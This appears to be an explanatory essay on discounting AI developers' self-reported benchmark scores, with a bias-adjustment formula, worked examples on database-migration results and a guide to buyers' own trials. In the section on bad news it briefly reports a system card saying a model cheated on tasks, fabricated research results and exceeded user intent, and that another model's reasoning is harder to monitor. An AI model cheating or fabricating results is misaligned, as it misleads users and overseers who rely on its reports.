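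For the migration row, ignoring the score means throwing away a 21.2-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol that luck is unlikely to explain.

### Believing the score

The best argument for believing developers' scores is that they have usually been close to right when outsiders could check them. On GPQA Diamond, they were only about one point higher than Epoch AI's. Accepting developers' scores also lets researchers compare more models than most could afford to test themselves. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models from ten developers using official documents and leaderboards, without running any tests.

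But two developers' scores can contradict each other, as they do on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the command-line test in Astra's launch table. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported, and Terminal-Bench has an official leaderboard.

| Source of the scores | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 88.0 | 83.4 | 4.6 |
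| Anthropic | about 81 | 84.3 | about −3 |
| Official leaderboard, each model in its developer's own harness | 83.4 | 83.1 | 0.3 |
| Official leaderboard, both models in the same harness | 78.2 | 80.4 | −2.2 |

OpenAI's figures put GPT-5.5 ahead of Fable 5, while the figures from Fable 5's developer put Fable 5 ahead. The companies used different harnesses, so neither has necessarily made a mistake. But each company's figures favour its own model, and the lead OpenAI reports is 4.3 points larger than GPT-5.5's largest lead on the official leaderboard.

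Readers can see this conflict because Terminal-Bench is public. On an internal test, only one company's scores would exist, so readers would see no conflict. Trusting scores until a conflict appears therefore works worst for internal tests.

### Discounting the score by a stated amount

Medical researchers sometimes correct studies for their expected bias. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes analyses in which O'Rourke and colleagues adjusted observational studies because other research suggested that the median one overstates a treatment's effect by 30%. If OpenAI's table overstated Astra's leads by the same 30%, dividing by 1.3 would correct them. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 would fall from 6.1 points to 4.7, and its lead over Sol from 21.2 to 16.3.

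When a reader states how much they discount a score, other people can see the discount and argue with it. A reader who is sceptical but doesn't state a discount may hardly discount a favourite company's scores at all, while discounting a rival's heavily.

A flat percentage discount is a poor choice. It treats a test of 20 tasks like a test of 1,000, and it can never turn a reported lead into a deficit. Nobody has measured the right percentage for closed AI tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a related objection about models that may have memorised public test questions. Some models do much worse on new questions and others hardly differ, so correcting a whole leaderboard by one average amount produces "false precision".

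Turner and colleagues use a better method, which treats the bias itself as uncertain. Four assessors estimated the likely biases in each of eight studies. The researchers then adjusted each result for the estimated bias and widened its margin of error to allow for doubt about that estimate. The treatment then looked about 10% more effective, and the variance of the result almost tripled. So adjusting for bias may reduce a reader's confidence in a result more than it changes the result, and it can even raise the result.

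### The discount formula

A similar method works for a lead in a launch table. Suppose that

reported lead = true lead + bias + noise.

The reader needs six numbers:

- d is the reported lead.
- m is the lead the reader would expect from other evidence, and v is the variance of that expectation.
- b is the expected bias in the developer's favour, and t is its variance.
- s is the sampling variance, which comes from the number of tasks.

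The estimate of the true lead is then

m + w(d − b − m), where w = v/(v + t + s).

The reader subtracts the expected bias from the reported lead, then moves their earlier estimate of the lead, based on other evidence, a fraction w of the way towards the result. The fraction is close to 1 when the other evidence is vague, the test is large and its bias is well understood. It falls towards 0 if the other evidence is precise, the test is small or its bias is very uncertain.

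The weight comes from the standard way to combine two independent estimates, which is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The corrected lead, d − b, has variance t + s, and the expectation has variance v. The corrected lead's share of the total weight is therefore [1/(t + s)] / [1/(t + s) + 1/v], which simplifies to v/(v + t + s).

The two simpler policies are special cases. Ignoring the score means setting w to 0, which leaves the reader's earlier expectation unchanged, and believing it means setting w to 1 and b to 0. The standard deviation of the final estimate is √(v(1 − w)).

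### Applying the formula to Astra's leads

The coding table on OpenAI's launch page gives scores for Astra, Fable 5.1 and Sol on four public tests. Astra's leads on those tests give a rough idea of what to expect on migrations.

| Public coding test | Lead over Claude Fable 5.1 | Lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2.1 | 20.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| FrontierCode Extended | 0.9 | 3.9 |
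| FrontierCode Main | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Mean (m) | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Variance (v) | 6.4 | 74.6 |

If the migration test has 200 tasks and each model was tested on its own sample, the sampling variance is about 23.7 for the lead over Fable 5.1 and 23.8 for the lead over Sol. If the expected bias is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3, then b = 2 and t = 9.

For the lead over Fable 5.1, w is 6.4/(6.4 + 9 + 23.7), or 0.16. The estimated lead is 3.0 + 0.16 × (6.1 − 2 − 3.0), or 3.2 points, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way. That is almost exactly what the public tests implied, so the migration row should hardly change anyone's view of which model is better.

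For the lead over Sol, w is 74.6/(74.6 + 9 + 23.8), or 0.695. The estimate is 7.9 + 0.695 × (21.2 − 2 − 7.9), or 15.8 points, with a margin of about 9.4. Here the row doubles the expected gain. Astra's improvement over Sol varies so much across the public tests that even a doubtful new result is informative.

The bias figure of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3, is a judgement. Epoch AI's comparison suggests a bias of about 1 point on an easy public test, while the Terminal-Bench 2.1 figures suggest 4 points or more when companies choose different harnesses. The figure covers both estimates, since it implies that the bias probably lies between −4 and 8 points.

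The grader could add to the bias if OpenAI used one of its own models. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that can process images graded one another's conversations and their own. The average model gained 2.6 points from grading its own work, and the weakest gained 12.9. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) found almost no such effect in graded reports. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.03 higher and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 lower, when average scores were around 4. An ordinary program grading the migrations would not introduce this bias.

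The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Estimated lead over Fable 5.1 | Estimated lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, bias of 2 points (standard deviation 3) | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| No bias at all | 3.7 | 18.0 |
| Bias of 5 points (standard deviation 5) | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| 50 tasks | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 tasks | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| The public leads are also 2 points too high | 1.5 | 15.2 |
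| Terminal-Bench 4.0 left out of the expectation | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Expectation taken from outside runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

The lead over Fable 5.1 stays between 1 and 4 points throughout. The amount of bias in the migration row hardly affects the lead because the row gets so little weight. The expectation matters more, but it also rests on scores that OpenAI published. For example, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions on both FrontierCode tests.

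There is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't understate every rival's score. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, OpenAI reports the same scores for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as Terminal-Bench, which built the test, measured.

Outside runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1 give Astra a smaller advantage than the four public rows do. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) puts Astra at 87.3%, Sol at 85.8% and Fable 5.1 at 85.0%, all in the same harness. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* puts Fable 5.1 ahead, at 91.4% to Astra's 89.9%. Averaging the two gaps gives Astra an expected lead of 0.4 points over Fable 5.1. But these models score close to the top of the scale, so there is little room for a large gap. The last row of the table keeps the variances from the launch page, because two outside results are too few to estimate new ones.

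The estimate for Sol depends heavily on one public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which supplies most of the expected gain. The other three leads average 3.7 points and are close together, so without that test the formula attributes most of a 21.2-point gain to chance and cuts it to 5.7. That cut is probably too large, because three results from two families of tests are a poor guide to how much leads can vary, and Artificial Analysis' own run supports Astra's high score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

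Even the differences among the four public leads over Fable 5.1 may be due to chance alone. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between two models' scores could have a standard error of up to 6 points. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives margins of error of about 3 points on individual scores, which is more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on that test. If chance explains most of the variation among the leads, v should be smaller and the migration row should get even less weight.

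### Why different claims need different discounts

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but companies have used it to claim that their models can reason at graduate level.

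OpenAI introduces its coding table by calling Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Astra on both FrontierCode tests in that table. Even if every score is right, the scores don't fully support the claim.

The migration row could support at least four claims, and some of them deserve much more trust than others.

The claim that Astra completes 63.9% of database migrations needs the heaviest discount. A grader that wrongly rejects a tenth of all correct answers lowers both models' scores in a comparison, though it barely changes the gap between them. The score depends even more on how hard the tasks are, and OpenAI hasn't described the tasks. The 63.9% is therefore almost useless to a company trying to forecast its own success rate, which could easily be 30% or 90%.

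**Astra is better than Sol.** This claim is the most believable of the four. OpenAI knows how to run both models and probably used the same harness for both. But an old model's score can change when the developer retests it. When OpenAI launched Sol, it reported a score of 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. In Astra's table, Sol has 90.4% and Astra 91.5%, so Astra is 1.1 points above Sol's new score but 0.7 points below its old one.

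The changes don't always favour the new model. Sol's score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 62.6% at its launch to 65.7% in Astra's table, probably because OpenAI used a different version of the test. OpenAI warns in a system card that earlier models' scores may differ slightly from those at launch. Changes of two or three points could wipe out Astra's gains of 1.9 and 2.6 points on OpenAI's internal chemistry and design tests, but not a gain of 21.2 points.

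A developer's claim to beat a rival, such as "Astra is better than Fable 5.1", needs a larger allowance for bias, because the developer chooses how to run the rival's model. Running every model in the same setup helps, and Türkoğlu credits Mistral with doing so for Mistral 7B, but that setup can still suit one model better than another.

Drug companies face a similar choice when they test a competitor's drug. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* examined trials that compared newer antipsychotics. Two doctors read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials without seeing the drugs' names, and the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

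Doses were one possible reason. Some trials allowed up to 12 mg a day of risperidone, although research had found that 4 to 8 mg worked best and higher doses caused more side effects. Others limited olanzapine to 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. The researchers stress that they can't prove these choices changed the results. An AI developer testing a rival's model can similarly choose a harness and effort setting that are easy to defend but don't suit the model.

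**Astra will do better than Sol on a customer's own migrations.** Even a perfectly fair test may involve different work from the customer's. Turner and colleagues separate flaws within a study from differences between the study and the reader's question. The reader can add another variance for those differences to the denominator of w. If Astra's gain on the customer's migrations could easily differ by 10 points from its gain on OpenAI's, the added variance is 100, and the expected gain over Sol falls from about 16 points to 12.

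### When a developer reports bad news

Readers can usually trust a result more when it hurts the company that published it. In GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI reported that its new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, and that GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. R&D World reports that METR, the outside tester, also encountered the cheating.

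The same formula applies to unfavourable results. Suppose a developer reports that its new model is 5 points behind a rival on an internal test. If the developer's harness favours its own model by 2 points, the corrected gap is 7 points. Selective reporting is less likely here, because a company that wanted to hide bad results would have left this one out. The reader can therefore use a smaller bias than for a favourable result, but has no reason to think the true gap is smaller than 5 points.

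It isn't always obvious which results are bad news for the developer. In the migration row, Sol's low score makes Astra's improvement look bigger, even though it also puts Sol below Claude Fable 5.

A developer's admission about one test can also give readers reason to discount its results on another. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, but a reader who believes this should put less trust in Astra's good results on safety tests that depend on that reasoning.

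### Questions to ask about an internal score

A reader with five minutes can ask:

1. Is the claim about the score itself, a gain over an older model, a lead over a rival, or my own work?
2. How many tasks were there, and could luck explain the gap?
3. How large is the gap between the same models on public tests, preferably ones that an outsider ran?
4. Who chose the harness and effort setting for the rival's model?
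5. Would the company have published the result if it had gone the other way?
6. Would a smaller gap change my decision?

The last question can save the most work. A customer who would buy Astra with a 3-point lead as readily as with a 6-point lead doesn't need to find out which figure is right.

### Running a trial on the buyer's own tasks

A company with a large migration ahead can do better than any formula for discounting a score by testing the models on part of the migration. *Benchmarking Agentic AI* (Pileggi, 2026) describes large companies with more than 1,500 scripts to convert. Pileggi works for phData, which sells migration services, so he may be describing the harder jobs, but a company with that many scripts has plenty of material for a trial.

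The number of scripts to test depends on the decision. About 90 scripts chosen at random from 1,500 are enough to estimate one model's success rate to within 10 percentage points. Comparing two models can take many more. The table assumes that both models get the same scripts, their results have a correlation of 0.5, and the buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the usual 95% threshold.

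| True lead on the buyer's scripts | Scripts needed |
|---|---|
| 16 points | 75 |
| 10 points | 190 |
| 6 points | 520 |
| 3 points | 2,100 |

About 75 scripts would be enough to check whether Astra improves on Sol by the 16 points estimated above. Confirming that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 3 points would take more scripts than the migration contains, so a buyer choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 should probably decide on price and speed. In Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Astra cost $1.34 per task and took about four and a half minutes, while Fable 5.1 cost $3.07 and took more than eight.

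Running both models on 90 tasks would cost about $400 at those prices. Real migration scripts may cost several times as much, and the staff who check the results will probably cost more than the models. The buyer should also include any newer models on sale by then, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra have already taken the top places in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

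The trial itself has five steps:

1. List all the scripts and draw 90 at random, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. If many scripts are near copies of one another, draw more.
2. Before running anything, write down what counts as success. A good rule is that the old and new databases must return the same results for the same queries.
3. Run each model in the harness the company will actually use, with the same time and spending limits, after reading each developer's advice on settings.
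4. Hide the models' names from whoever checks the work.
5. Count the scripts that only one model converted correctly. If there are 22 of these, they would need to split about 17 to 5 before luck became an unlikely explanation.

The buyer should count silent errors separately, because a script that fails visibly is much less dangerous than one that quietly corrupts customers' records. Even if a model makes no silent errors on 90 scripts, its true silent-error rate could be as high as 3.3%, or about 50 scripts out of 1,500. So whichever model the buyer chooses, it should keep the old database running for a while after the switch and compare the two systems' results.
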